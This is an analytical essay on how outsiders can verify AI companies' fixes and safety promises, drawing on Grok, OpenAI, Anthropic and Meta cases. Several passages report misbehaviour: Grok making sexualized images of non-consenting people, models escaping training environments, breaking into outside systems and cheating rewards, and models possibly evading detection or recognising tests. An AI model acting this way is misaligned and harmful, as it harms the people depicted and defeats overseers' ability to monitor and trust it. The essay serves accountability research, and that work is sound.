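Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI apologized late on Friday and gave a more specific cause. On the night of July 7, a change to the code that prepares Grok's instructions had accidentally restored some old ones, which stayed active for 16 hours. xAI said it had found three lines responsible by experimenting with the instructions, including removing parts of them. Those lines told Grok to be unafraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply "just like a human" and be engaging. xAI removed the old code and said it had restructured the system.

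The statement also called the cause "independent of the underlying language model", according to Wccftech's *Grok meltdown xAI apologizes after 16 hour rampage echoing extremist posts*. That is only partly convincing, because although the three lines explain why Grok began to echo extremists that night, a model that praises Hitler when told to match the tone of a conversation has a weakness itself. Deleting the lines does not remove that weakness, and another developer could trigger it by writing similar instructions for an innocent purpose. Outsiders could test for it by giving the same model those three lines and an extremist post through xAI's API, the interface that lets other software use the model.

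On July 8, xAI removed an instruction from Grok 3's prompt that permitted "politically incorrect" statements, but the instruction soon returned. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk’s views* noted that the prompt for Grok 4, the new version, also permitted such statements. The Decoder also reported that on July 15 xAI restored an earlier prompt with the permission to the public Grok on X.

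This may have an innocent explanation. The permission isn't among the three lines xAI blamed, so xAI may have removed it on July 8 as a precaution, and its experiments may have shown that it wasn't a cause. Or xAI may have wanted the permission all along and removed it only while the scandal lasted. Results from the experiments with and without the permission would help decide between these explanations. Either way, an observer who took the removal as a sign that xAI no longer wanted "politically incorrect" answers would have been wrong within a week.

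xAI made two more prompt repairs in mid-July, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes on his blog (Willison 2025). When someone asked Grok 4 for its surname, which it doesn't have, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" joke. When someone asked what it thought about a topic, it searched for Musk's opinion. xAI added a line requiring answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis", and another telling it not to trust outside sources about its own identity. The company later added "even when asked" to the second instruction, presumably because the original wording had missed a case. Each addition dealt with a question that somebody had already asked, so a fair test would have to use questions that xAI had not yet seen.

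After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's prompts. Willison found that the published history does not include the line about offending the politically correct, which xAI partly blamed for the July posts. This fits xAI's account that the line came from old code, but it also means that people who relied on the published prompts to follow such repairs could not have seen it.

### Grok's image restrictions of January 2026

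In late December 2025 X added a button that let users edit any image on the platform with Grok. Many used Grok to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the report of an investigation under Canadian privacy law, lists the repairs. On January 8, xAI blocked requests to Grok's public account on X for sexualized images of identifiable people, and limited image generation there to paying subscribers. On January 14, it extended the block to the Grok chatbot inside X and to the standalone Grok app and website. It also refined its automatic content filters, and X revised its guidance for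 safety staff. None of these early measures involved retraining the image model.

The restrictions had an effect. The commissioner cites AI Forensics, another nonprofit, which found people in minimal clothing in over half of the Grok images it sampled from late December, and in close to 10% of those from January 13 and 14. X told the commissioner that "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" had fallen by about half. X did not give the starting number, and xAI provided no figures for the app and website, so it is not known how many such images Grok was still producing.

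Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reports a retest by nine journalists, six men and three women, in the United States and Britain. They gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another, fully clothed, and asked it to put the person in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They invented scenarios in which the person in the photograph had not consented. They did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts.

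The full counts appear in The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*.

| | January 14–16 | January 27–28 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 55 | 43 |
| Sexualized images | 45 (82%) | 29 (67%) |

In 31 of the 45 successful requests from mid-January, the journalists had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the image to degrade the person. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests.

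The late-January batch of requests is the better test of the repair. xAI told the Canadian commissioner that it had extended its block on January 14, the day the journalists began, but its lawyers later told a Dutch court that strict safeguards had been in place worldwide "as of at least 20 January". If the later date is right, the mid-January requests came too early to test the safeguards. Whichever date is right, Grok still fulfilled two in three of the late-January requests, which came a week or more after the repair.

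Reuters could not tell whether the lower rate reflected a change to Grok or chance. If nothing had changed and the requests were independent, a gap at least this large would still appear by chance about one time in ten. Some requests were follow-ups in the same conversation, so they weren't fully independent. Journalists also chose the requests to probe a weakness, so 67% is not Grok's failure rate in ordinary use.

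An observer might infer either of two norms from the January restrictions. xAI may forbid Grok from making sexualized images of people without their consent, or it may mainly want to keep such images from flooding X publicly. The Reuters results fit the second norm better. Grok's public account had stopped producing the images in large numbers, but the chatbot still made them for users who said the person did not consent. Technical difficulty probably doesn't explain this, since the journalists stated the lack of consent explicitly and three rival products refused. Still, xAI may have wanted to stop the images everywhere and done the work badly, and it kept adding safeguards.

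Other tests found similar gaps. On January 16 the Guardian reported that it could turn photographs of clothed women into short videos of them stripping down to bikinis, and post the videos on X. In June, WIRED found dozens of sexualized images and videos of famous women on public Grok pages. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that the material disappeared after WIRED asked about it. Deleting those files would stop that complaint even if Grok could still produce more like them. But the site hid when the files were made, so the discovery alone doesn't show that the safeguards were failing in June.

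### What a quick patch can tell an observer

A developer could fairly object that a quick patch is a sound first response. When a chatbot is insulting people or generating images that undress them, nobody should wait months for a retrained model. A careful developer will filter the output or change the prompt at once, so a quick patch can't count against the developer.

A quick patch is weak evidence that a developer holds a norm, but a later repair that reaches the cause is stronger evidence. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that 95% of developers with the norm would patch a scandalous fault within days, as would 90% of those without it. The likelihood ratio for a patch is about 1.06, which moves an observer's belief that the developer holds the norm from 50% to 51%. Now suppose that 70% of developers with the norm would follow the patch with a repair that reaches the cause,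 compared with 20% of those without it. The ratio for such a repair is 3.5, which raises a belief of 50% to 78%. If enough time passes and no such repair appears, the ratio is 0.3 / 0.8, or 0.375, which lowers a belief of 50% to 27%.

How long outsiders should wait for a repair depends on its level. OpenAI took three days to start a rollback and a week to name the training signals, but retraining and testing a new model can take months. Outsiders may also miss deeper repairs. If half of those repairs were invisible, outsiders would see one from only 35% of developers with the norm and 10% of those without it. Seeing none would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.65 / 0.9, or 0.72, and would lower belief that a developer has the norm only from 50% to 42%.

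The objection is weaker when haste doesn't easily explain the scope of a patch. xAI patched Grok's public account first, on January 8, but that choice is weak evidence of its norms because a developer in a hurry might well start with the busiest part of its product. It is harder to explain as haste that xAI left the private chatbot open to the same requests in late January.

### Designing a retest

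Outsiders can find out how far a repair reaches by testing three sets of requests. For the payroll agent, these might be:

- The original request. The tester asks for the summary of staff costs again, with the same password in the same place.
- Close variants. The password becomes an access token, the payroll folder becomes a folder of medical records, or the user phrases the request differently.
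- Different tasks under the same norm. If the norm is that an agent uses only the access people have given it, the tester might ask for a purchase that needs a manager's approval and leave the manager's account open.

An agent that passes only on the original request has probably received a narrow patch. If it also passes on the variants but buys the item through the manager's account, the developer has fixed the use of stored passwords but not unauthorized access in general. Passing every test suggests that the repair covers the general norm against unauthorized access, but the tests should also include harmless tasks, because an agent that refuses nearly everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

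A dispute in the Netherlands shows why repeating the original request isn't enough to test a repair. Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online sexual abuse, sued xAI and X over Grok's images. On March 9, 2026, the companies' lawyers wrote that their clients "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok permitted intimate images of real people without consent. According to Amsterdam District Court's *Interim judgement* (2026), Offlimits used Grok that same day to turn a photograph of a real man into a video of him undressing.

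The lawyers had asked Offlimits for its account details, exact prompts, dates and results so their clients could investigate. They later told the court that the companies had repeated the prompts and that Grok inside X had refused them. The judge found that this did not remove doubt about the safeguards and ordered xAI to stop generating such images of people living in the Netherlands without their express consent.

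Asking for the details was reasonable, since a company can't easily fix a fault it can't reproduce. But once a developer has a tester's prompts, it can block them, and repeating them then shows little about how the product handles other prompts. Testers should give the developer some of their successful prompts and keep comparable ones for the retest. The retest should also cover different ways of reaching the product, because a safeguard may cover one and miss another. The judge noted that the companies' measures applied to Grok inside X and to its website, but apparently not to the separate app.

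Comparing behavior before and after a repair is harder, because outsiders usually start testing only after an incident. The New York Times got around this in its study of Grok's politics by applying old system prompts through the API. It also tested a business version that runs without those prompts, which gave much more neutral answers, according to The Decoder. This is good evidence that the slant came from the prompts rather than training. However, the method can only replay prompts the tester knows about, which would exclude the missing line from July, and the model behind the API may not be the one that answered the public at the time. Organizations that expect to need a baseline can run a fixed set of requests every month and save the answers.

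### The rule of three

A single failure disproves a claim that something is impossible, as the video did in Amsterdam. Showing that a repair works takes many more trials, because an occasional fault can easily go unnoticed.

Suppose an agent fails with probability p in each independent trial. The probability of seeing no failures in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians conventionally set this probability to 5% and solve for p. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

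p ≈ 3 / n

By the *rule of three*, if an agent has no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Sixty clean trials therefore still allow a failure rate of 5%. The exact calculation agrees closely, since an agent that fails 5% of the time passes all 60 trials 4.6% of the time. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 1,000 at the same confidence level takes about 3,000 clean trials.

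Even a low failure rate can produce many failures in a popular product. OpenAI said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the sycophancy episode. If each of them had one conversation a week in which the fault could occur, a failure rate of one in 1,000 would produce 500,000 failures a week. A newspaper that tried 60 such conversations would have a 94% chance of seeing no failures.

The rule applies only to the kind of trial the tester ran. If 60 trials consist of six prompts repeated ten times each, and the outcome depends almost entirely on the prompt, the tester effectively has six independent trials, and the exact upper bound is 39% instead of 5%. A random sample of ordinary requests also doesn't show what happens when users search for gaps, because it might contain none of the tricks they use. X and xAI told the Canadian commissioner that some people had got around Grok's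 safeguards with innocent-looking words such as "paint" and "floss", and Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that guides to evading the January restrictions circulate publicly.

The law also limits testing. The companies told the Amsterdam court that they had not tested prompts specifying a minor's age because doing so is illegal. The judge considered this inconsistent with their categorical claim that Grok could not produce sexual images of children. Their reason for not testing may have been sound, but it left them without a test to support that claim.

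### Why a changed result may not mean a repair

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can fail on one try and succeed on the next. Suppose Grok fulfills a certain forbidden request 30% of the time. A company that repeats the request once will get a refusal 70% of the time even if it has changed nothing. It would need nine refusals in a row to bring the chance of getting that result without a repair below 5%. A fair comparison therefore requires running each prompt many times before and after the repair.

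Developers also change their models without telling anyone. OpenAI said it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and that it had not proactively announced the update that made the model sycophantic because it expected the change to be subtle. X and xAI did not tell Reuters what they had changed between the two batches of requests. A tester who finds better behavior in March than in January may be seeing the promised repair, an unrelated update, or a different model behind the same name.

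Statistical tests can detect such changes through a public interface. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) presents a method for testing whether a service's answers and those from a known copy of the model could have come from the same source. Using about ten answers per prompt, the method typically detected a modified model about 77% of the time. Of 31 commercial services tested that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of the originals.

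Meta publishes its Llama models, so the researchers had a copy to compare against. For a closed model such as GPT-4o, outsiders would have to compare new answers with ones they had saved earlier. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) adds that tests based only on a model's text struggle to detect subtle substitutions, or a service that sends only some requests to a different model. Even a test that detects a change in the answers can't show whether it came from a new system prompt or from retraining, which have different implications for the developer's norms.

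A model may also behave better when a request looks like a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which from real use. The best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. A model that can identify a test doesn't necessarily act differently in one, but this ability makes results from artificial-looking scenarios less certain. The Reuters requests, from ordinary users with plausible stories, have an advantage over a standard list of forbidden questions because they look less like a test.

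Agents are harder to retest than chatbots because their behavior depends on the files, tools and permissions around them. To repeat the payroll case, a tester would have to rebuild the office's folders, access rights and saved password, and then read the agent's log, since the final summary would look the same whether or not the agent used the password. Running 3,000 such trials could cost far more than sending 3,000 questions to a chatbot. A repair to the environment can also hide how the agent would otherwise behave. If a developer has moved all saved passwords out of reach, a clean result doesn't show whether the agent would now leave a password alone if it could reach one, so the tester would have to put one back to find out.

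### Behavior without the reason for it

A retest shows how a system behaves but not the developer's motives. A company whose system keeps failing may care about the problem but lack the skill or staff to solve it. Passing a retest doesn't prove that a company holds the norm, because fear of a penalty can lead to the same repair. The Amsterdam judge backed the order against xAI with a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million. If Grok later refused every request to undress a person living in the Netherlands, xAI could have made the change only to avoid paying.

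Testers can sometimes separate these motives by varying the conditions. They could send the same requests from several countries, using photographs of people who live in each. The restrictions that X announced in January differed by place, with extra limits in unspecified jurisdictions "where such content is illegal". If Grok refused to undress people in the Netherlands but undressed people elsewhere, the law would be the likely reason. Refusals everywhere could reflect either a general rule against such images or a company's finding that one worldwide filter is cheaper to run than a separate one for each country.

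## Claims of internal change that outsiders cannot check

After an incident, developers often promise to change how they work, for example by adding reviewers, monitoring their AI more closely or pausing some kind of training. Outsiders can retest a chatbot, but they usually would not notice if a promised change inside the company never happened.

### Five questions about a promise

An observer can take such a promise apart by asking:

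1. What changed? "We have strengthened our safeguards" doesn't identify a change. "A second engineer must approve every edit" does.
2. Where does it apply? A safeguard may cover one product, model or group of users and miss the rest.
3. From when? The change may still lie in the future, or may have happened before the incident.
4. For how long? Few promises have an end date, and companies can usually withdraw them.
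5. Who could detect its absence? The answer may be any user, a few outside specialists, or only the company's own staff.

How much an observer can learn from the absence of bad news depends on how likely outsiders would be to discover a broken promise. As an example with invented figures, suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer will keep a promise, and a year passes with no report of a breach. If outsiders would have discovered a broken promise 80% of the time, the probability that the developer kept it rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 83%. If they would have discovered it only 5% of the time, the probability rises to 51%.

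Even an honest company can be wrong about where a safeguard applies. In May 2025 Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers, automatic filters meant to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that those filters did not run on the company's chats with contractors until April 2026. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document in which the company disclosed it. Someone who had asked Anthropic only whether it used such filters would have received a true but incomplete answer.

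### xAI's three promises of May 2025

Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* paraphrases three reforms that xAI promised after the unauthorized edit that made Grok talk about South Africa. The company would publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub so that the public could comment on every change. It would also add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems had missed.

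| | Published prompts | Extra review | Monitoring team |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | xAI posts the text | Unspecified "additional checks" | Staff look for bad answers |
| Where it applies | Grok's system prompts | Edits to Grok's prompt | Grok's answers |
| From when | "From now on" | No date | No date; xAI was still assembling the team |
| For how long | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
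| Who could detect its absence | Anyone who obtains a prompt in use and compares it | xAI's staff | xAI's staff; outsiders may notice slow reactions |

Outsiders can see only the changes made to published prompts, and at first xAI did publish its prompts. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared eight developers in November 2025. It found that only xAI and Anthropic disclosed the system prompts of their leading models, and it credited xAI with doing so regularly. When xAI announced in July 2025 that it had adjusted the prompts to stop Grok from searching for its surname or for Musk's opinions, Willison found the matching edits on GitHub.

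The record was incomplete even then, since it lacked a line that xAI partly blamed for the antisemitic posts that month. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison noted that xAI updated the collection by hand, called this inadequate, and suggested publishing new prompts there automatically when they go into use. The collection also had limited coverage. 404 Media reported that Grok's website was exposing the prompts for personas including a therapist, a romantic companion and a conspiracy theorist, none of which appears in the Future of Life Institute's list of what xAI had published.

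The updates then became rare. A copy of xAI's GitHub page from late October 2025 or soon after shows that the prompts were last updated on September 2. *grok-prompts*, an entry on the software-tracking site SourcePulse, puts the latest edit six months before the end of May 2026, or around November 2025. By April 2026, *System Prompts Leaks*, a public collection of prompts from many developers' products, included those of a newer version, Grok 4.2. xAI therefore appears to have released a model with its own prompt without updating the official collection. The institute's word "regularly" was reasonable in 2025 but no longer accurate by the following spring.

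Outsiders also could not confirm that the published prompts matched the ones in use. The published files are templates that xAI's software fills in when it runs. An outsider could ask Grok to print its instructions, but the answer can be unreliable. In July 2025 a user reported that Grok 4 Heavy would not show its prompt. Willison at first took this for a deliberate restriction, then learned that it might be a display fault. Another user got the model to print a prompt, but it might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a search. Willison concluded that nobody outside could tell. If Grok's answers include a line that is missing from GitHub, that is a good reason to ask questions, but finding no such line doesn't prove that the two texts are the same.

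xAI's promise of extra review depends on what counts as changing the prompt. xAI said that in July 2025 a change to the code that prepares Grok's instructions accidentally restored old lines. If the new checks covered edits to the prompt's text but not to that code, xAI could have kept its promise and still let unreviewed instructions reach the public. Or reviewers may have looked at the code and missed the problem. xAI has not published enough to distinguish these explanations.

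Outsiders have little evidence about the monitoring team beyond xAI's word. In its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, xAI (2025) wrote that it monitors the public's interactions with Grok, "observing and rapidly responding" to risks, but it gave no staff numbers, hours or response times. The old instructions stayed active for 16 hours in July, and xAI first blocked sexualized images about a week or more after X launched its editing button. These delays don't prove that the team didn't exist, because its members may have seen the problem at once and lacked the authority to act. But delays this long give an observer no reason to think round-the-clock monitoring is more likely.

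In the same framework, xAI wrote that it will deploy a model only if the model is dishonest in less than half of cases on MASK, a public test of whether a model lies under pressure. The threshold is lax, but outsiders with access to the model can run the test themselves.

xAI's lapse in publishing its prompts is mild evidence that it has also neglected the two promises outsiders can't check, since it has even less to lose by breaking those. But reviewing prompts protects xAI from further embarrassment, while publishing them mostly helps its critics, so staff may have kept up the reviews even as publishing lapsed.

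### OpenAI's unverified patches

OpenAI let one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, examine its internal system for monitoring AI agents in a pilot review from July 21 to August 11, 2026. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two could study internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises, and employees accompanied them. METR and Redwood announced on October 22 that the review had found several weaknesses. OpenAI had told them by then that it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the patches.

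OpenAI's statement answers the first of the five questions fairly well, since the 61-page internal report gives the company a definite list of weaknesses to fix. The claim covers only "production safeguards", and outsiders don't know whether that phrase includes all of the weaknesses. The patches have no public dates. It is also uncertain how long they will last, because the reviewers assessed the system as it stood on or before July 21, OpenAI was already expanding it during the review, and a new version could bring back an old weakness.

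The public can't tell whether a patch is missing, because it saw only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from that summary, and the reviewers could not independently disclose what it had removed. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, which relays a CNBC report, the reviewers said the pilot was never meant to make the monitoring system fully transparent to the public.

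METR and Redwood could detect a missing patch if OpenAI gave them access again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as having preliminarily agreed to another METR assessment of its monitoring. That prospect makes OpenAI's claim to have patched the problem more credible than one no outsider will ever check, because METR could find out within months if it was told something false. The claim would be much more credible if METR reran its original tests with some new variants and published whether they still worked.

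### Anthropic's post of August 31, 2026

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a long, detailed account of internal changes after its models broke into outside organizations' systems. It covers several measures with different dates, and a reader who overlooks the dates will misjudge what the company did in response.

Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments and, during the pause, built a classifier to catch models probing or escaping them. By August 31, most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review and others for an updated classifier. The post does not give the number of environments in either group or the dates the pause began and ended. Only Anthropic's staff could have known whether an environment that was supposed to be paused had kept running.

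Anthropic also wrote that it had reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presented this as a current step. But Anthropic says the effort began in early April, before it knew of the incidents, and that most teams had met the criteria for returning to their earlier work by early summer. The reassignment is therefore evidence that Anthropic took security seriously in the spring, but it was not a response to the July disclosures.

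In April, Anthropic also began a month-long freeze on changes to training environments. During the freeze, it flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could win by cheating, and reinstated them only after staff had fixed them. The company admits that its human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, an embarrassing detail that makes the rest of its account somewhat more believable.

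People outside Anthropic can confirm some of the promised changes. Anthropic says it asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to isolate the test from the internet by default, state in each prompt what is in and out of scope, and monitor the model as it works. Those organizations know whether Anthropic asked and whether it still gives access to testers who don't comply, so they are a good place to start for an observer who wants to check the post.

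Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, had asked Anthropic for more evidence. In a letter of September 2, he complained that the company had withheld its logs and had not said which period, models and types of test its review of 141,006 runs covered (Casar, 2026). Anthropic had assured him that the safeguards on its public products "would have prevented the behavior identified in these three incidents". Casar replied that nobody outside the company could evaluate this claim without the logs. Without the original prompts and environments, outsiders can't replay the incidents, though they can test the public safeguards on similar tasks.

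In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic conceded that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It added new tests, including a hacking exercise deliberately misconfigured so that a model can't solve it within the permitted scope. Other testers could build a similar exercise and try it on released models. The results would show whether the models still have the problem, but not whether Anthropic runs its own version of the test.

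Better results in such tests could still be misleading. In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) warned that it might become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. METR added that ordinary pre-release tests can't rule this out, since doing so takes deep access to internal systems. Anthropic wrote that it had modified its training classifier to avoid rewarding models for evading it, but an outsider who sees fewer reported escapes can't tell whether the change worked.

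### How often companies keep their promises

There is one systematic attempt to check a set of promises by AI companies. In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust from 15 companies, and Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the commitments into 30 indicators, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. The researchers searched for documents that the 16 companies had themselves published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company 1 or 0 on every indicator, agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

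The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could use to copy it, and eleven of them scored zero. The paper's abstract gives the average for this commitment as 17%, which matches the individual scores the paper reports, but its results section gives 22.9%.

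These scores measure disclosure. A company that protected its model weights well but published nothing about it received a zero, and the researchers acknowledge that most of the commitments did not require publication. The scores can also be too generous. A company could earn a point for describing a practice even if it never carried it out. Most companies scored full marks on labeling AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they make no models that produce either. The researchers also gave credit for a constructive step even when the company did something else that worked against it.

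A zero is more informative for some promises than for others. One commitment was to reward outsiders who report flaws, and eight companies scored zero on it. A company that offered such rewards would almost certainly advertise them, because people have to know about a reward to respond to it. Suppose 95% of companies with a reward program would publicize it, but only 30% of those with strong security for their model weights would describe it. Suppose also that companies publish nothing about measures they lack. An observer who initially gave each measure a 50% probability should then, if a company is silent on both, lower the probability of a reward program to about 5%, but that of strong weight security only to about 41%.

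Companies can also withdraw a promise. Anthropic (2026) dates the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models, to September 2023. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that a new version in February 2026 dropped this pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company now publishes a *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that sets out some of its highest-priority goals. Goals are less binding than a pledge, because a company can miss them without breaking its word.

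The withdrawal shows that the pledge lasted only until Anthropic chose to revise it, but not that the pledge was empty. A company that had never meant to pause could have kept the words and ignored them, with little risk until somebody tested them. Anthropic removed them publicly and drew criticism, which suggests that it, or its lawyers, expected the words to constrain it. Six months later it paused part of its training without the old pledge, so a policy's wording is an imperfect guide to conduct, whether or not it includes a pledge.

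### Why developers keep changes secret

Developers have good reasons to withhold some details. A full description of how a company guards its model weights would help a thief, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. In its framework, xAI reserves the right to redact what it publishes to protect public safety, national security and its intellectual property. AI companies also fear that outside evaluators could pass proprietary information to rivals, according to The Straits Times. And some information isn't theirs to release, because a government or another company shared it in confidence.

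Litigation, such as California's suit against OpenAI, gives developers another reason to stay silent. American federal courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later repair to prove that the defendant was at fault, though they can admit evidence of it for other purposes. Explaining what went wrong is therefore legally riskier than describing the repair.

These reasons justify withholding the details of a safeguard more than its outline. xAI could publish how many people monitor Grok at night, and Anthropic could publish how many training environments were still paused, without helping an attacker much. Wang and colleagues argue similarly about weight security that, because at least one company had disclosed something on every indicator, the others could probably disclose more. When a developer withholds even dates and numbers, security is a less convincing explanation.

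### Change logs, attestations and cryptographic proof

A dated change log is the simplest remedy. On GitHub, each edit carries a digital fingerprint computed partly from the edit before it, so anyone who saved an earlier copy can tell if the company has rewritten the history. But the company's own computers supply the dates, so outsiders also need independent copies to establish when a text became public. A log proves that the company published certain words, but not that the log is complete or that the product used those words. Anthropic has logged changes to the prompts of its Claude apps since August 2024, but the Future of Life Institute notes that the log doesn't cover the API and that the published text omits descriptions of some tools the model can use.

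A log can also show that an activity has stopped. xAI runs Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, and publishes Grok's decisions on suggested edits. According to Lawfare, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism analyzed those records and found that Grok typically decided on a suggestion within about three minutes in the first months, but that its decisions fell to almost none around April 24, 2026. If xAI published a similar count of the problems its monitoring team handled, outsiders would have some way to notice if the team stopped working.

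A signed attestation is a formal statement by a named person or company that a particular fact is true. The signer has to be specific and is responsible if the statement is false, though the attestation doesn't prove the fact. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, has built attestations into its agreement to assess OpenAI from inside. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless it establishes the finding independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. A refusal is then also evidence, but weak, since lawyers may advise against signing even a true statement.

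Cryptography lets outsiders verify narrower facts without relying on the developer's word. A *hash function* turns a text into a short code, and changing even one letter changes the code completely. xAI could publish the code for each prompt on the day it went into use and release the prompt itself later. Anyone could then recompute the code and confirm that xAI had not altered the text since. To stop people from testing guesses at the prompt, xAI would add a random string before computing the code. But this only proves that the text existed on that day, so xAI could still publish the code for one prompt and run another.

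*Remote attestation* addresses that gap with special hardware. When a server starts, a protected part of the chip computes the hash of the software it has loaded and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer built in. A user's device can check the signature and compare the hash with a published one before it sends anything. If the hash covers the model and the system prompt, the user learns that this server loaded exactly those files. Users still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the hashed software, and a proof from one server doesn't cover the others. Researchers are also developing mathematical proofs that show an answer came from a particular model without revealing the model, but producing one takes far more computation than producing the answer.

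These methods could show whether the prompt on GitHub was the one Grok was using, but they would reveal less about whether xAI kept its other promises. xAI could configure its servers to load a prompt only if it had been signed with two employees' separate keys. Outsiders could then verify that every change was signed with both keys, but one person might hold both, or the second employee might have signed without reading the change. Cryptographic proof cannot show that someone is monitoring Grok's answers at three in the morning, but testers could report harmful answers at that hour on several nights and record how long xAI takes to act.

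## Evidence from inside the company: documents, staff and investigators

Testers who send Grok harmful requests at three in the morning can time xAI's reaction, but they can't tell whether a slow reaction means that nobody was on duty or that the person on duty lacked the authority to act. Finding out requires internal documents, employees who will talk, or investigators whom the company lets in. Such sources can reveal a decision as the company made it, before anyone prepared a public explanation. But the person who leaks a document, or the company that sets an investigator's terms, still controls what outsiders see.

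### Meta's written rules for its chatbots

In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots would hold sexual conversations with users who had registered as minors. Meta called the newspaper's scenario "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical", but also added restrictions. An observer relying on that reply would have concluded that Meta prohibited such conversations and that the testers had forced a rare failure.

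Four months later Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, titled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when they built and trained the company's chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, along with its chief ethicist. The rules allowed a chatbot to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation, but not to describe sexual acts to the child. They also allowed it to give false information if it acknowledged that the information was untrue, and to help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

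Meta confirmed the document was authentic. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the passages about children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that the company had removed them after Reuters asked about them. He also acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta had not revised some other passages that Reuters flagged, and it declined to share the updated document.

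A rule that a company approves before an incident is stronger evidence than a statement it makes afterwards. Meta wrote its standards for contractors to follow rather than for the public, and they applied to training, one of the places where an operative norm takes effect.

How much the passages strengthen the evidence depends on how likely they are to have been included by mistake. Suppose, using invented figures, that an observer initially sees a 10% chance that a company permits romantic conversations with children, and that 60% of companies that permit them would have an approved rule saying so. If 1% of companies that forbid these conversations would have such a rule in their standards by mistake, the likelihood ratio is 60, and finding the rule raises the probability to 87%. If 5% would, the ratio is 12 and the probability rises only to 57%.

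There are two reasons to doubt that the passage was a mistake. It distinguished romance from descriptions of sexual acts, which suggests that somebody had thought about where the limit should be. And at the end of August 2025, Meta told TechCrunch that it was now training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers, and acknowledged that it had previously considered some of those conversations appropriate.

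According to the document, the standards did not necessarily describe "ideal or even preferable" answers, so it shows what Meta tolerated, not what it wanted. It also doesn't show how contractors applied the rules. Stone's admission about enforcement could mean that they let through conversations the rules prohibited, or that they blocked some the rules allowed. Training examples and contractors' decisions would settle this better than another version of the rules.

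### Records that come out in court

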